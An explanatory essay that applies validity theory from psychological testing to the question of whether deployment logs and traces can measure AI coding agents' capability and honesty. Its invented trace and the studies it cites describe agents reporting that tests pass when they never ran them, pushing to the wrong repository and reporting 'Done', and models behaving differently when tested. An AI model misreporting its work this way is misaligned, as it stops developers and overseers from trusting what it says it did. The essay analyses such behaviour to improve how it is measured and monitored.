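# Can logs and traces from deployed AI systems support valid judgements of safety and capability?

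## What do deployment logs record, and what is inferred from them?

A deployment log stores the conversations people had with an AI system in real use, the actions it took, the errors that came up and the feedback users left. Developers read these logs to find faults. Developers, outside evaluators and regulators also use them to infer how capable the system is, how often it misbehaves and whether a new version is safer than the old one. An examiner makes a similar inference when judging a pupil's ability in algebra from their answers, and educational and psychological testing has long had standards for when such inferences are justified. But deployment logs, unlike algebra tests, were not designed to measure anything.

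Much of the recent research concerns coding agents, which are programs that use a large language model to read and edit files, run commands and report back to a developer. Their logs are detailed, so a reader can often check what an agent claimed against what it did.

### From a trace to a construct

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix how an invoicing program reads dates and to make sure the tests pass. The agent replies that it will correct the date parser and then run the test suite. It opens the parser file and receives the contents. It changes two lines, and the editing tool confirms the change. Then it writes that it has fixed the parser and that all tests pass, although it has not run any of them. The developer clicks the thumbs-up button, but comes back the next morning to complain that the build is failing.

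A trace is the ordered record of one run, from the request to the closing message. It includes instructions, messages, tool calls (the commands an agent issues to other software), tool results and the final output. A deployment log holds many traces along with the data surrounding them, such as a user's thumbs-up or complaint. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes such logs as semi-structured. The logging software sets the structure, such as the type of each event and how calls relate to one another, while the contents are mostly free text.

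It matters who wrote each part of a log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, separate three records in every session: the agent's stated plan, the tool calls it executed, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the surrounding software records the calls. In the invented trace, the plan and the report both mention a test run, but the list of calls doesn't include one. Across 5,851 real sessions, they found that a final report mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of these omissions are probably innocent, since a summary is meant to leave things out, but a developer who reads only the summary cannot tell whether the agent took an action without reporting it or never took it.

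Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, similarly distinguish between links in a trace that the software logged directly, links that a later reader inferred, and links that the agent only declared. They rate declared links as the weakest. For example, when an agent reports "All tests pass", only its word links that claim to a test run.

Logs can also be incomplete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to find breakdowns in real sessions. One of the model's two recurring errors was to attribute a fault to the agent when the relevant file or tool call was missing from the log. An unlogged test run could similarly make an agent look worse than it was.

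An evaluator cares about the invented trace because it may help show whether the agent reports its work honestly. Honesty about completed work is a construct, an attribute that evaluators try to measure but cannot observe directly. The mismatch between the closing message and the list of calls is an indicator, an observable event that the evaluator takes as evidence about the construct. The percentage of such mismatches over a thousand sessions is a signal, which here means any quantity that someone computes from logs and treats as evidence about the system.

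The value of an indicator depends on the rule that defines it and on how that rule is implemented. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, counted an agent as having "claimed success" if one of its last three non-empty messages stated success and the final message had no hedge. One of the study's indicators also required the last test run to have passed, and it came to 61.3%. An independent re-implementation of the same written rules gave 56.3% for the same agent behaviour.

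The construct must also be distinguished from related ones, above all from doing the task well. The invented fix may be perfectly good, and the tests might have passed had the agent run them. An agent can also pass real tests and still give a false report. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that merged its changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", although it had pushed to the wrong repository and the change never reached the place the user had asked for. A measure of test results would have missed the false report.

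### Benchmark logs and deployment logs

The invented trace would look much the same if it had come from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known right answers. The difference is that someone evaluating a benchmark trace also has the right answer to check it against.

In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend a program stage by stage, 73.8% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing. Only 52.7% of those stages then passed a hidden test suite, compared with 50.4% of all stages. Passing the agent's own tests was therefore very weak evidence that the work was right, and this could be discovered only because the benchmark included the hidden suite. *AgentSWE* (2026) similarly checks agents' statements against the records of a simulated environment. One agent said that a commit had been applied exactly once, but the environment had recorded that it was never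 applied locally.

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) comes closest to a designed test for the behaviour in the invented trace. Parikh ran 14 agent configurations on the same six small repositories, three times each, and compared every final message with the command log. One measure was the number of runs in which the agent claimed that tests pass without running any, ran a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these things in five of its eighteen runs and Claude Code in two. Most configurations never did. Eighteen runs each is a small sample, but every agent had the same tasks, so task differences cannot explain the different results.

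A deployment log usually has neither a known answer nor a common task. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from open-source developers who had opted in to a logging tool. The dataset is rich, with about 229,000 prompts, 2 million tool calls, and a line-by-line record of which committed code came from the agent and which from the human. But it lacks a hidden test suite for each request, or even a full statement of what the developer wanted. Yang and colleagues gathered 395 claims from these sessions that a user had challenged and the agent had then admitted or corrected. These were the easy cases, because both parties already agreed that there was a problem, yet for 56 of them the records did not establish the state of the work well enough to say exactly what had been wrong with the claim.

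### Why evaluators want deployment evidence anyway

The case for deployment logs rests on the weakness of tests run before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, gives three reasons why such tests are a poor guide to how often a model will misbehave after release. The tests may not cover the breadth of real use. Test designers often choose prompts because they tend to cause failures, so the failure rate on them differs from the rate in ordinary traffic. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently.

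Benchmarks for coding agents mostly test whether an agent can patch a well-described problem, which leaves out some of what users ask for. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that real users' most common specific request was to understand existing code (18.2% of prompts), ahead of writing new code (12.1%). Their sample is skewed towards early adopters willing to publish their sessions.

The fullest official account of the field is NIST AI 800-4, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, held three workshops in April and May 2025: one with 33 federal experts, one with 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and a large one with 157 attendees. They also reviewed 87 papers. Out of this they made six categories of monitoring:

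- functionality (does the system still work as intended?)
- operations (is the service consistent?)
- human factors (is the system transparent to people, and its output good?)
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with rules
- large-scale impacts

Their main finding is that everyone wants such monitoring, but best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary are "nascent". Attendees complained that it was often unclear what to monitor and how, and that they had no reliable correct answers to check a live system's output against.

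The NIST report records what practitioners said and reviews literature found by a search that closed in June 2025, but it contains no measurements of its own. Most studies of real coding sessions appeared later. They have improved the counting, but the counts are not yet validated measures. Honest reporting has no obvious place among the report's six categories. It could fall under functionality, under human factors because it concerns transparency, or under security, where the report discusses deceptive behaviour.

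### Five kinds of signal

User ratings are the simplest signal to collect. In the invented case, the log contains a thumbs-up for a false report because the developer rated the message before he could tell it was false. Perhaps few users leave ratings, and those who do may not be representative. One attendee at the NIST workshops expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy.

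Evaluators can use logs to count retries, edits, interruptions and abandoned sessions without surveying users. In SWE-chat, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its output in another 45.7%. Of the code that agents produced, 59.4% survived into what users committed. This share rose to 65.0% in sessions where the agent wrote practically all the code, which Baumann and colleagues point out may mean better code or less scrutiny.

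A person or, more often, an LLM judge (a language model that reads the transcript and marks what happened in it) labels the transcripts. Two of these studies show how much the results depend on what the labeller looks at. Tang and colleagues labelled 16,118 episodes, from 20,574 sessions, in which a developer visibly objected to something, and found inaccurate self-reporting in 22.58% of them. Yang and colleagues sampled 435 work reports at random, whether or not anyone had objected, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. The two percentages are not comparable, because only the random sample can include false reports that nobody noticed.

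An incident count is the number of harmful events that someone reported, either inside a company or to a public database. Rao and colleagues note that each public database applies its own criteria, and their attendees remarked on how much the entries depend on news coverage. The count can therefore rise because more harm occurred or because the news covered more of it.

The remaining kind comes from replay. Before users have access to a new model, an evaluator gives it the opening of a recorded conversation and scores what it does next.

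### The claim, and what sort of claim it is

Suppose a company has logs from two coding agents. Its evaluation team writes that agent B makes fewer unsupported claims that tests passed than agent A does, and concludes that B reports its work more honestly and should be released.

The sentence sounds reasonable, and people make decisions based on sentences like it. The reasoning goes from a count to a comparison, then to an attribute of the agent, and then to a decision. Specialists in testing call such a chain of inferences, with the evidence for each link, a validity argument. Each link can fail separately. *Built on Broken Assumptions* notes that claim rates depend on whether a model writes any closing text. An agent that finishes its work without writing anything never makes an unsupported claim, so it would do very well on the team's signal. Parikh counts editing files and then saying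 almost nothing as a failure, so the same habit would worsen that score. Neither score alone establishes which agent is more honest.

How much evidence the team needs also depends on which of four things it wants to say.

One trace is enough to show that a behaviour can occur, if the record is complete and interpreted correctly.

Estimating how often this happens is harder, because a rate needs a denominator and a defensible sample. Yang and colleagues randomly sampled 500 sessions, took one report from each session that had one, and were left with 435 reports after exclusions. Even then, their figure of 37.24% is the share of reports, in sessions from SWE-chat's users, that contain any kind of unfaithful claim, so the rate for unfaithful claims about passing tests could be far lower.

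The team can say that B misreports less often than A only if it has rates for both from comparable work, counted under the same rule. Tang and colleagues chose not to compare models because one of their two sources did not record which model was running, and in the other a single model family accounted for 94.9% of the labelled responses. Parikh makes the work comparable by setting identical tasks, but these are six invented scenarios rather than real use. Even a sound comparison would not show whether B is fit for release, because B could misreport half as often as A and still do so too often.

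No log can establish that B never makes false claims about tests, even if the log contains none. If B makes such a claim in one session out of a thousand, independently each time, a log of a thousand sessions has about a 37% chance of containing no case. A team can, however, name a rate above which it would expect to have seen one. Williams and colleagues did this before looking at the outcome, hypothesising that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would turn up in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 in 100,000 or more.

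## What do validity frameworks from testing require?

Most testing specialists now use "validity" to mean the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. A mark of 80% on an algebra test may be good evidence that a pupil can solve linear equations but poor evidence that she is ready for calculus. Specialists therefore need to know what a teacher intends to conclude from the marks before they can judge whether the test is valid. Similarly, the percentage of unsupported claims in a deployment log could justify a bug report but not a release.

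### From valid tests to valid interpretations

Psychologists used to validate a test mainly by correlating its scores with a criterion, an outcome they already accepted as the thing of interest. An employer may not care how well applicants manipulate blocks, but a block test can still predict something he does care about. This method needs a criterion that everyone accepts, and an attribute such as anxiety has none. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) explained how to validate a test without such a criterion. Cronbach and Meehl had both served on the American Psychological Association committee that introduced the term "construct validity".

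Their example is an invented test, X, whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. If the tester only wants to predict sweating, he need only report the coefficient and the test conditions. Once he says that X measures proneness to anxiety, he has to address other explanations, such as that X measures academic ambition. Suppose X also correlates 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. A theory of anxiety would predict the first two results, and the weak correlations with class and vocational aims count against the explanation that X measures ambition.

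Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the theory that predicts which correlations to expect. The network is a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and, at some points, to things people can observe. For example, one law might be that anxious students sweat more when they face failure. A construct gets its meaning from its place in the network, and anyone who proposes a construct must make public each step from it to observation so that others can reject it. Cronbach and Meehl admitted that psychology's networks were crude and only half explicit.

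An evaluation team could sketch a small network of testable predictions about whether an agent is honest about completed work. An honest agent's reports should become less confident after a command fails. An agent that claims to have run tests it never ran should also misreport other steps more often than most agents do. Its rate of false claims should not depend much on the length of its closing messages.

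The people who use a construct must also agree on the network. Cronbach and Meehl imagined one researcher who takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another who includes repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces the second researcher that a test measures aggressiveness convinces the first that it does not. Similarly, two teams could agree on every event in a log and still disagree about which agent is more honest, if one follows Parikh in counting silence after an edit as a failure and the other counts only false statements.

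AI researchers have recently adopted the principle behind these frameworks. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's remark that one does not validate a test, but "only a principle for making inferences".

In her 1957 monograph *Objective Tests as Instruments of Psychological Theory*, Jane Loevinger added a requirement she called structural fidelity, which means that a score should combine its parts in the same way that the parts of the attribute fit together. Borsboom, in his dissertation *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, counts her among the realists, who hold that a trait exists whether or not anyone tests for it. Cronbach and Meehl's network does not require this view.

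### Messick's six aspects

Samuel Messick brought these strands together in a 1989 handbook chapter and a later article, *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995). He treats validity as a single judgement about whether the evidence supports both an interpretation of a score and the actions people base on it. By "score" he means any summary of consistent behaviour, including the behaviour of objects and institutions. One of his examples is the school dropout rate, which comes from records that schools keep anyway. The percentage of sessions with a false report is also a score in this sense.

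Messick names two main threats to validity. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a measurement leaves out part of the attribute. For example, a count of false claims about tests covers only part of honesty, since agents can also misreport edits, deletions and deployments. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when something other than the attribute affects the score. Difficult wording in an algebra test lowers the marks of poor readers, however good they are at algebra. Similarly, skipping the closing message lowers an agent's count of false claims without making it more honest.

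Cronbach and Meehl had already shown how to roughly estimate the size of the second threat. Suppose theory says that creativity is independent of knowledge, yet a creativity test correlates 0.40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant. If the test also correlates 0.60 with performance on a laboratory puzzle that requires creativity, then tentatively at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share therefore lies between 36% and 84%. The team with agents A and B cannot make this estimate, because a correlation across two agents is always perfect unless they tie. The team could use separate sessions as data points, but the correlation would then mostly reflect which sessions are prone to false reports, and the team wants to know how the agents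 differ.

Messick divides validity evidence into six aspects. The table pairs each with its nearest equivalent in the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), which three American professional associations publish jointly.

| Aspect | What a test developer must show | What this means for a deployment log | Nearest source of evidence in the 2014 *Standards* |
|---|---|---|---|
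| Content | The tasks are relevant to the attribute and represent its important parts | The logged work and the counted events cover the kinds of reporting that "honest" refers to | Test content |
| Substantive | Test takers really use the processes that the theory describes | False reports come from the process the theory describes, and not, say, from a tool result that the software cut short | Response processes |
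| Structural | The scoring rule matches the structure of the attribute | False test claims, hidden deletions and overstated fixes belong together before anyone adds them into one score | Internal structure |
| Generalizability | The meaning of the score holds across tasks, occasions, groups and raters | The rate holds for other users, projects, weeks and labellers | No separate source |
| External | Scores correlate with what they should correlate with and not with what they shouldn't | The rate agrees with designed tests of honest reporting and does not just follow message length | Relations to other variables |
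| Consequential | Score use has the intended benefits, and any harm does not come from a flaw in the measurement | Choosing agents by the rate leads to more accurate reports, and not simply to fewer reports | Consequences of testing |

The *Standards* treat the five entries in the last column as sources of evidence for a single concept of validity, as Messick did with his aspects. Generalizability has no separate entry in that column because the *Standards* cover part of it under relations to other variables and cover consistency across occasions and raters in a separate chapter on reliability. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025) still take their definition of validity from the 2014 edition.

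The substantive row is probably the least familiar to people who work with logs. Messick thought that directly studying the process behind a response might provide the most illuminating evidence. He suggested asking people to think aloud as they worked, or timing the separate parts of a task. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, students often get a mathematics question wrong because they misread it, so a low score can't be taken simply as a sign of weak mathematics.

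Messick did not require all six kinds of evidence every time, but a developer who leaves one out must argue that the omission is defensible. A good case for one use also does not carry over to another. Shepard (2016), a specialist in educational assessment, says that researchers should evaluate validity for particular uses. Messick's scheme includes a four-cell matrix that separates interpretation from use and evidence from consequences. Shepard calls this matrix a mistake because it led people to split apart things that belong together.

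### Kane's argument, applied to the two agents

A team with limited time needs to know where to begin with these six aspects. Michael Kane, another testing specialist, proposed in 1992 that the developer first write out the reasoning from the observed performance to the decision, with the assumption behind each step, and then look for evidence where the reasoning is most doubtful. In his later work, the reasoning usually has four steps: scoring, generalization, extrapolation and decision. The evaluation team's case for releasing agent B uses all four steps, starting from a count of unsupported claims that tests passed.

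Scoring turns the transcripts into a number for each agent. It assumes that the log contains the tool calls that matter and that the labeller finds unsupported claims equally well for both agents. Equal accuracy matters more than high accuracy when comparing agents. A labeller that misses a third of the unsupported claims from both agents doesn't change their ranking, but one that misses only B's, because B words them unusually, can wrongly rank B higher.

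The team then generalizes from the logged sessions to all sessions of the same kind. This assumes that the log is a fair sample and that A and B had similar opportunities to make the false claim. If B's users rarely ask for tests, B will rarely claim to have run them.

Extrapolation here means inferring honesty about completed work in general from one kind of false statement. It assumes that an agent that does better on test claims also does better on claims that nobody counted. How hard this is to defend depends on what "honest" means. If it means how often an agent's reports match the record, the team can check the assumption by auditing other kinds of claim. But it may mean a disposition that explains why the reports match or don't, which is a theoretical construct rather than an observable attribute. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks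 Requires Nomological Networks*, notes that Kane draws this distinction and says that inferences about theoretical constructs typically need a nomological network.

The decision step goes from "B is more honest" to "release B". This step is justified only if the difference is large enough to matter, B's own rate is low enough to accept, B is no worse at anything else users care about, and the released version will behave like the logged one. The first three steps don't establish any of these conditions, however well the team carries them out.

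Writing the steps down does not guarantee that they are the right ones. In 1992, Kane examined seven assumptions behind a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. Messick noticed that none of them concerned the structural aspect. Kane had not asked whether strength in some algebra skills should make up for weakness in others, as the total score allowed. An honesty score could have the same problem if never lying about tests could offset a habit of deleting files without saying so. Messick's aspects are useful for finding such gaps, but Kane's steps are the better place to start.

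### Must honesty exist for a measure of it to be valid?

Some theorists think this literature has made validity far too complicated. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) say a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the results. A mercury thermometer is valid for measuring temperature because temperature exists and changes in it make the mercury rise or fall. On this definition, validity doesn't depend on what people conclude from the reading or do about it, though whether consequences belong to validity remains in dispute.

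The definition handles cases where correlation misleads. Among growing children, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. But shoe size does not measure reading ability, because learning to read does not make children's feet grow. Borsboom and colleagues therefore want validation research to study how an attribute affects a score, rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes.

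On the causal view, the counts for agents A and B measure honesty only if each agent has a property that can properly be called honesty, and the difference in that property causes the difference in the counts. Suppose that both agents run on the same model, but B's operator has instructed it to finish without a summary. The instruction would lower B's count without changing B's honesty. The count would then be a poor measure of honesty on the causal view, even if it correlated well with other measures across many agents.

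Most practitioners would probably agree that the instruction spoils the comparison. The first condition is more controversial. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a language model to have reasoning or morality as an inner attribute, rather than just behave like people who have it. Defenders of the causal view could point to research that traces behaviour to internal components of a model. He replies that this research has mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as a particular landmark or addition, and has not robustly mapped anything as broad as reasoning. Defenders could instead identify a capability with the behaviour itself, but then the causal account fails, because a model's behaviour on one set of tasks does not cause its behaviour on another.

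### Which account suits language models?

Freiesleben compares three accounts of construct validity: Cronbach and Meehl's nomological account, Messick and Kane's inferential account, and the causal account. He prefers the nomological account because it requires researchers to define a capability before they test for it, and he thinks the inferential account gives them too little help with that. He objects to the causal account because it makes claims about what exists inside the model, which the nomological account does not.

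Freiesleben works this out for reasoning. Researchers would begin with an established theory of human abilities, such as the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which sets out the narrow tasks that make up reasoning and how reasoning relates to other abilities. They would build and check a benchmark for each task, combine the results into scores for the abilities, and test whether those scores correlate across models as the theory predicts. Reasoning should correlate with working memory, for example, but not with emotional intelligence. If the correlations don't match the predictions, either the benchmarks or the theory may be wrong, and Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first. He accepts that a theory of human cognition may not fit language models.

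The main doubt about this proposal is whether anyone can carry it out. Borsboom wrote in his dissertation that psychologists' nomological networks are really "nomological sketchwork", too vague to pin down what their terms mean. Schimmack complains in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few researchers have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with such networks, so nobody knows how valid many popular measures are. Freiesleben answers that psychologists struggle to test the same people on many constructs, whereas running one more benchmark on the same model is easy.

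That answer is only partly convincing. A correlation across models needs many models as well as many tasks, and the models should differ in more than overall strength. If stronger models do better at nearly everything, nearly all the scores will correlate, and researchers will struggle to show that two abilities are distinct. This is harder still with deployment logs, because a company may have logs from only a few agents and cannot add a task to sessions that are already over. Researchers also have no obvious theory to borrow for honesty about completed work, which is not a cognitive ability and so falls outside Cattell–Horn–Carroll.

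Freiesleben's case against the inferential account is also weaker than his case against the causal one. Kane's approach does leave the construct thinly described if a team goes straight to the inferences, but Kane calls for a network at the point where one is needed. Freiesleben himself cites a proposal to treat the three accounts as complementary, with the network supplying the theory, the inferential account covering use, and causal explanation added where possible. He also grants that his preferred account would benefit from the inferential one if attention shifts to the legal or ethical implications of scores. A claim that ends in "release B" is about use, so it makes more sense to use Kane's four steps as the frame and bring in a network at the extrapolation step. Freiesleben's argument does establish the narrower point that a team that cannot say what honesty predicts should not use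 the word in its conclusion.

### Evidence in proportion to the claim

Salaudeen and colleagues build their framework around the fact that many useful claims don't mention a construct. They first ask whether a claim is about a construct or about something directly observable, which they call a criterion. Then they ask whether the evaluator measured what the claim is about or something else, and whether the inference from the measurement to the claim relies on a construct. The further the claim is from what was measured, the more evidence it needs.

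Solving problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad is much stronger evidence that a system can answer textbook questions in linear algebra than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Salaudeen and colleagues make the same kind of comparison with GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. If the claim is about accuracy on questions of that kind, the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subjects and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is that GPQA accuracy predicts results in a doctoral qualifying exam, the evaluator has to show that the two are correlated. A claim about general reasoning requires full construct validation, including evidence that the score agrees with other measures of reasoning and does not simply reflect something else, such as memorization. They add that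 AI constructs still lack explicit nomological networks, and they call their own ratings of the GPQA claims subjective.

The same approach lets the evaluation team choose how broad a claim to make. To say "In these sessions, B claimed an unrun test less often than A", the team needs little more than a complete log and an accurate count. "B misreports completed work of all kinds less often than A" is about a different observable, so the team would have to audit other claims and check whether the agents rank in the same order. To say "B is more honest", the team also needs a theory of honesty. If the evidence for the last claim fails, the first may still hold, and it may be enough for a team deciding which bug to fix next.

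One part of the framework fits benchmarks better than logs. Salaudeen and colleagues say that construct and criterion validity are trivially satisfied when an evaluator measures exactly what a claim is about. That is reasonable for the accuracy of multiple-choice answers, which a program can mark against a key. There is no such key for unsupported claims about tests, so somebody has to decide whether "everything looks good now" asserts that the tests passed. Even the team's most modest claim therefore depends on the scoring step in Kane's argument.

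Salaudeen and colleagues also allow evaluators to start from an existing measurement and work out which claims it can support. Anyone who starts from deployment logs has to work this way, because the records exist before anyone chooses a question. But this approach makes it easy to search twenty signals for one on which B beats A, and only then decide that this signal measures honesty. The team can guard against this by fixing the claim and the counting rule on one batch of sessions and testing them on sessions recorded later.

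## Can constructs be attached to traces that were not designed to measure anything?

An examiner who writes an algebra test decides what to measure before any pupil takes it. The team with agents A and B has to work in the opposite order. Its users chose the tasks and its engineers chose what the software would record before anyone considered using the records to assess honesty.

### How a designed test gets its meaning

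Testing specialists call the examiner's method evidence-centred design. Mislevy, Behrens and colleagues (2012), in *Design and Discovery in Educational Assessment*, take the order of its steps from Messick. The developer first decides which knowledge, skill or other attribute to assess, then which behaviour would reveal it, and then which tasks would bring out that behaviour.

In *Evidence-Centered Assessment Design*, Mislevy and Riconscente pose three questions: what are we measuring, how do we measure it, and where do we measure it? Each question corresponds to one part of the design. The student model lists the attributes to be measured. The evidence model contains the rules for turning a performance into observations and for combining those observations into a conclusion about the attributes. The task model describes the situations that test takers will face.

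A developer who wanted to test honesty about completed work might define it as claiming only the steps that the agent carried out. What an agent writes about a failed step would reveal this honesty or its absence, so the task has to make a step fail. The developer could build a repository whose tests cannot start because a package is missing, and tell the agent to finish only when all tests pass. This would give an agent that is inclined to bluff an occasion to do so. Every agent would get the same repository, as in Parikh's tests. None of this holds for the deployment log, where B may seldom have had a failure to hide.

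Many AI benchmarks are also published without a definition of what they measure. *A Measurement Science Roadmap* (Truong, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, roughly 22% of which lacked one. But a benchmark gives every model the same items, so someone can supply the definition later and still compare the models, which is much harder with a deployment log.

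In evidence-centred design, Mislevy and colleagues accept evidence from exam questions and also from situations that recur within a continuous performance, such as a game or a simulation. The team could apply this to deployment logs by first defining honest reporting, then searching for sessions where a test command failed, no later run succeeded, and the agent still wrote a closing message. Those sessions would be a rough substitute for the designed repository.

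Traces would be a rough measure because agents partly choose their own situations. For example, an agent that never runs tests never has to report a failed run. Designers of computer-based tests know this problem from games and simulations, in which players may never reach the part where they could show a skill. *From byproduct to design factor* (Goldhammer, Hahnel and colleagues, 2021) describes one remedy from PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds. Its 2015 collaborative problem-solving tasks included "rescue" agents, which gave test takers who got lost the information they needed to continue. This remedy can't be applied to sessions that have already ended.

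### What testers learned from clicks and response times

PISA and PIAAC, a similar survey of adults, moved from paper to computer during the 2010s, and the testing software began to record when each click and key press happened. Goldhammer and colleagues call a variable built from these records a process indicator, because it describes how a person worked rather than whether the answer was right. They want separate evidence for what each indicator means, even when the test's ordinary scores are valid.

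In one PIAAC question, people see a page of simulated search results and are asked to bookmark every job site that requires neither registration nor a fee. Two sites qualify. One person's log records a click on the link to a qualifying site 164,959 milliseconds in and a click on the home button at 166,984. From these events, the researcher works out that the person spent about two seconds on a relevant page. The researcher then adds up the time from all such visits and uses the total as an indicator of how much attention the person gave to the relevant information.

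The sum is easy to calculate, but its interpretation depends on how the question was designed. People had to open a site to read about its fees, so the log shows which site they had open. If all the information had been on the results page, the log would not have shown which entry a person was reading, and the researcher would have needed an eye tracker. Even when people have to open each site, someone who daydreams in front of a relevant page is counted as paying attention.

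What response time indicates also depends on the task. On a hard question, people who spend longer on the relevant information should be more likely to succeed, and a very quick response may show that someone didn't try. On an easy question, a competent person finishes fast, so a long time is more likely to be a sign of trouble. Response times may also vary with disability and neurodiversity, so for some people a long time may reflect neither effort nor confusion. Zumbo, Maddox and Care (2023) discuss this problem in *Process and Product in Computer-Based Assessments*, and add that assessment researchers have not agreed even on what response process data are.

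The same action by a coding agent can also mean different things in different contexts. Reading thirty files before making an edit may be careful in a large, unfamiliar program but wasteful when the user wanted a spelling mistake corrected. The order of actions matters too. An agent that runs the tests before it edits anything is probably reproducing the fault, while one that runs them afterwards is checking the repair. A team that only counts test runs per session can't distinguish the two. Goldhammer and colleagues similarly say that pressing a button can be a different action depending on what the person did before.

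One check they recommend is to vary a feature of the task that should trigger the process in question and see whether the indicator changes. If the number of files read measures care, an agent should read more files before a change that affects the whole program than before one that affects a single function. The team can look for sessions that happen to differ in this way, but it can't hold everything else about them constant.

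Goldhammer and colleagues allow researchers to start from logs that were not designed for measurement. They warn, however, that the logs may lack the events a researcher needs, and that the researcher has to do without the theoretical arguments that would have shaped a purpose-built question. The OECD's *The uses of process data in large-scale educational assessments* describes a shift in their own field away from treating such data as a by-product of testing and towards collecting them by design.

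### A record is neither the behaviour nor the construct

*The Measurement-Entitlement Gap* (2026), a preprint posted in July without peer review, argues more generally against inferring constructs from records. It concerns employers who try to infer how engaged their staff are from emails, message timing and wearable sensors. It distinguishes a stored email from the act of helping a colleague, and that act from engagement. The preprint identifies four gaps between record and construct. The last column of the table extends them to coding agents, which the preprint does not discuss.

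| Gap | What it separates | Engagement at work | Honest reporting by a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The behaviour and its record | The email server misses the conversation that made an email unnecessary | The log misses a test run that another program started |
| Representation | The record and the data that a model analyses | Messages become counts and sentiment scores | A two-hour session becomes a three-sentence summary |
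| Proxy-label | The construct and the label that stands in for it | A questionnaire score or a manager's rating stands in for engagement | A thumbs-up stands in for an accurate report |
| Interpretation | What the output predicts and what people say it means | "Likely to resign" becomes "disengaged" | "Likely to draw a complaint" becomes "dishonest" |

The proxy-label gap is the least obvious. Nobody can directly observe a person's engagement, E, so the employer gives out a questionnaire whose score is Y = m(E) + ε, where m is the way the questionnaire turns engagement into a score and ε is everything else that affects the answers, such as a wish to please the boss. The employer then trains a model to predict Y from people's messages. The model can become very accurate partly by learning to predict ε. For example, people who flatter their managers in emails may also flatter the company in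 questionnaires, and the model will rate them as engaged. High accuracy therefore shows only that the model reproduces the questionnaire scores. The employer has replaced a few questions with surveillance to avoid relying on self-report, but the meaning of the model's score still depends on self-report. The preprint's name for this is the "invasive proxy paradox".

The recording gap is usually narrower for coding agents, because the software around an agent executes the calls it logs, whereas an email server captures only a small part of a person's working day. The gap is wider for effects outside that software. A log may show the command that published a website but not whether the site went online.

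Evaluators can also get better labels than employers can. They can check an agent's claim about tests against the list of calls instead of relying on a thumbs-up, while an employer has no comparable record of engagement. But employers can ask people about their engagement, and the preprint defends self-report as a proper source of evidence about subjective experience, which is part of what engagement means. Evaluators can't rely on self-report to measure honesty, because an agent's answer to "Do you report your work honestly?" is only as reliable as the agent is honest.

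Traces of an agent's behaviour are as hard to interpret as traces of a person's. A slow reply to an email can come from low motivation, a heavy workload, illness or a different time zone. An agent's false report that "all tests pass" can come from a tool result that the software cut short, an instruction to sound confident, or a readiness to bluff.

The other half of the preprint is about entitlement. Being able to compute a score does not make it a justified measurement, and even a justified measurement may be one that nobody is entitled to make. Recording an event, reading the record, inferring an attribute from it and using the inference each require separate permission. These arguments rest on privacy, consent and employers' power over staff, so they don't apply straightforwardly to an agent, but they do apply to the users whose messages fill the log. A developer who pasted in a client's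 code to get a bug fixed did not thereby agree to a study. If the team then labels users as frustrated or careless, it is inferring attributes of people as well as of the agent. Monitoring can also weaken the evidence. The preprint describes employees who move their conversations to unmonitored channels. Users who expect someone to read their sessions may likewise keep sensitive work out of them, and the log would then cover less of what the agent does.

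### Letting the records suggest the construct

Some teams don't start with a construct at all. They let the data suggest one, usually in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, typically by answering a fixed question about it.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups the summaries whose lists lie close together.
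3. A language model reads some of the summaries in each group and writes a name for the group.
4. The team counts the conversations in each group.

Anthropic built a system called Clio in 2024 to study conversations with its Claude models in roughly this way. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) moved from studying what people talk about to studying the values Claude expresses.

Suppose the team runs the four steps on 10,000 of B's sessions. One group has 400 summaries like "Agent said the export worked; user found that it did not". The language model labels this group "Agent overstates completed work", and a dashboard soon shows a rate of 4%.

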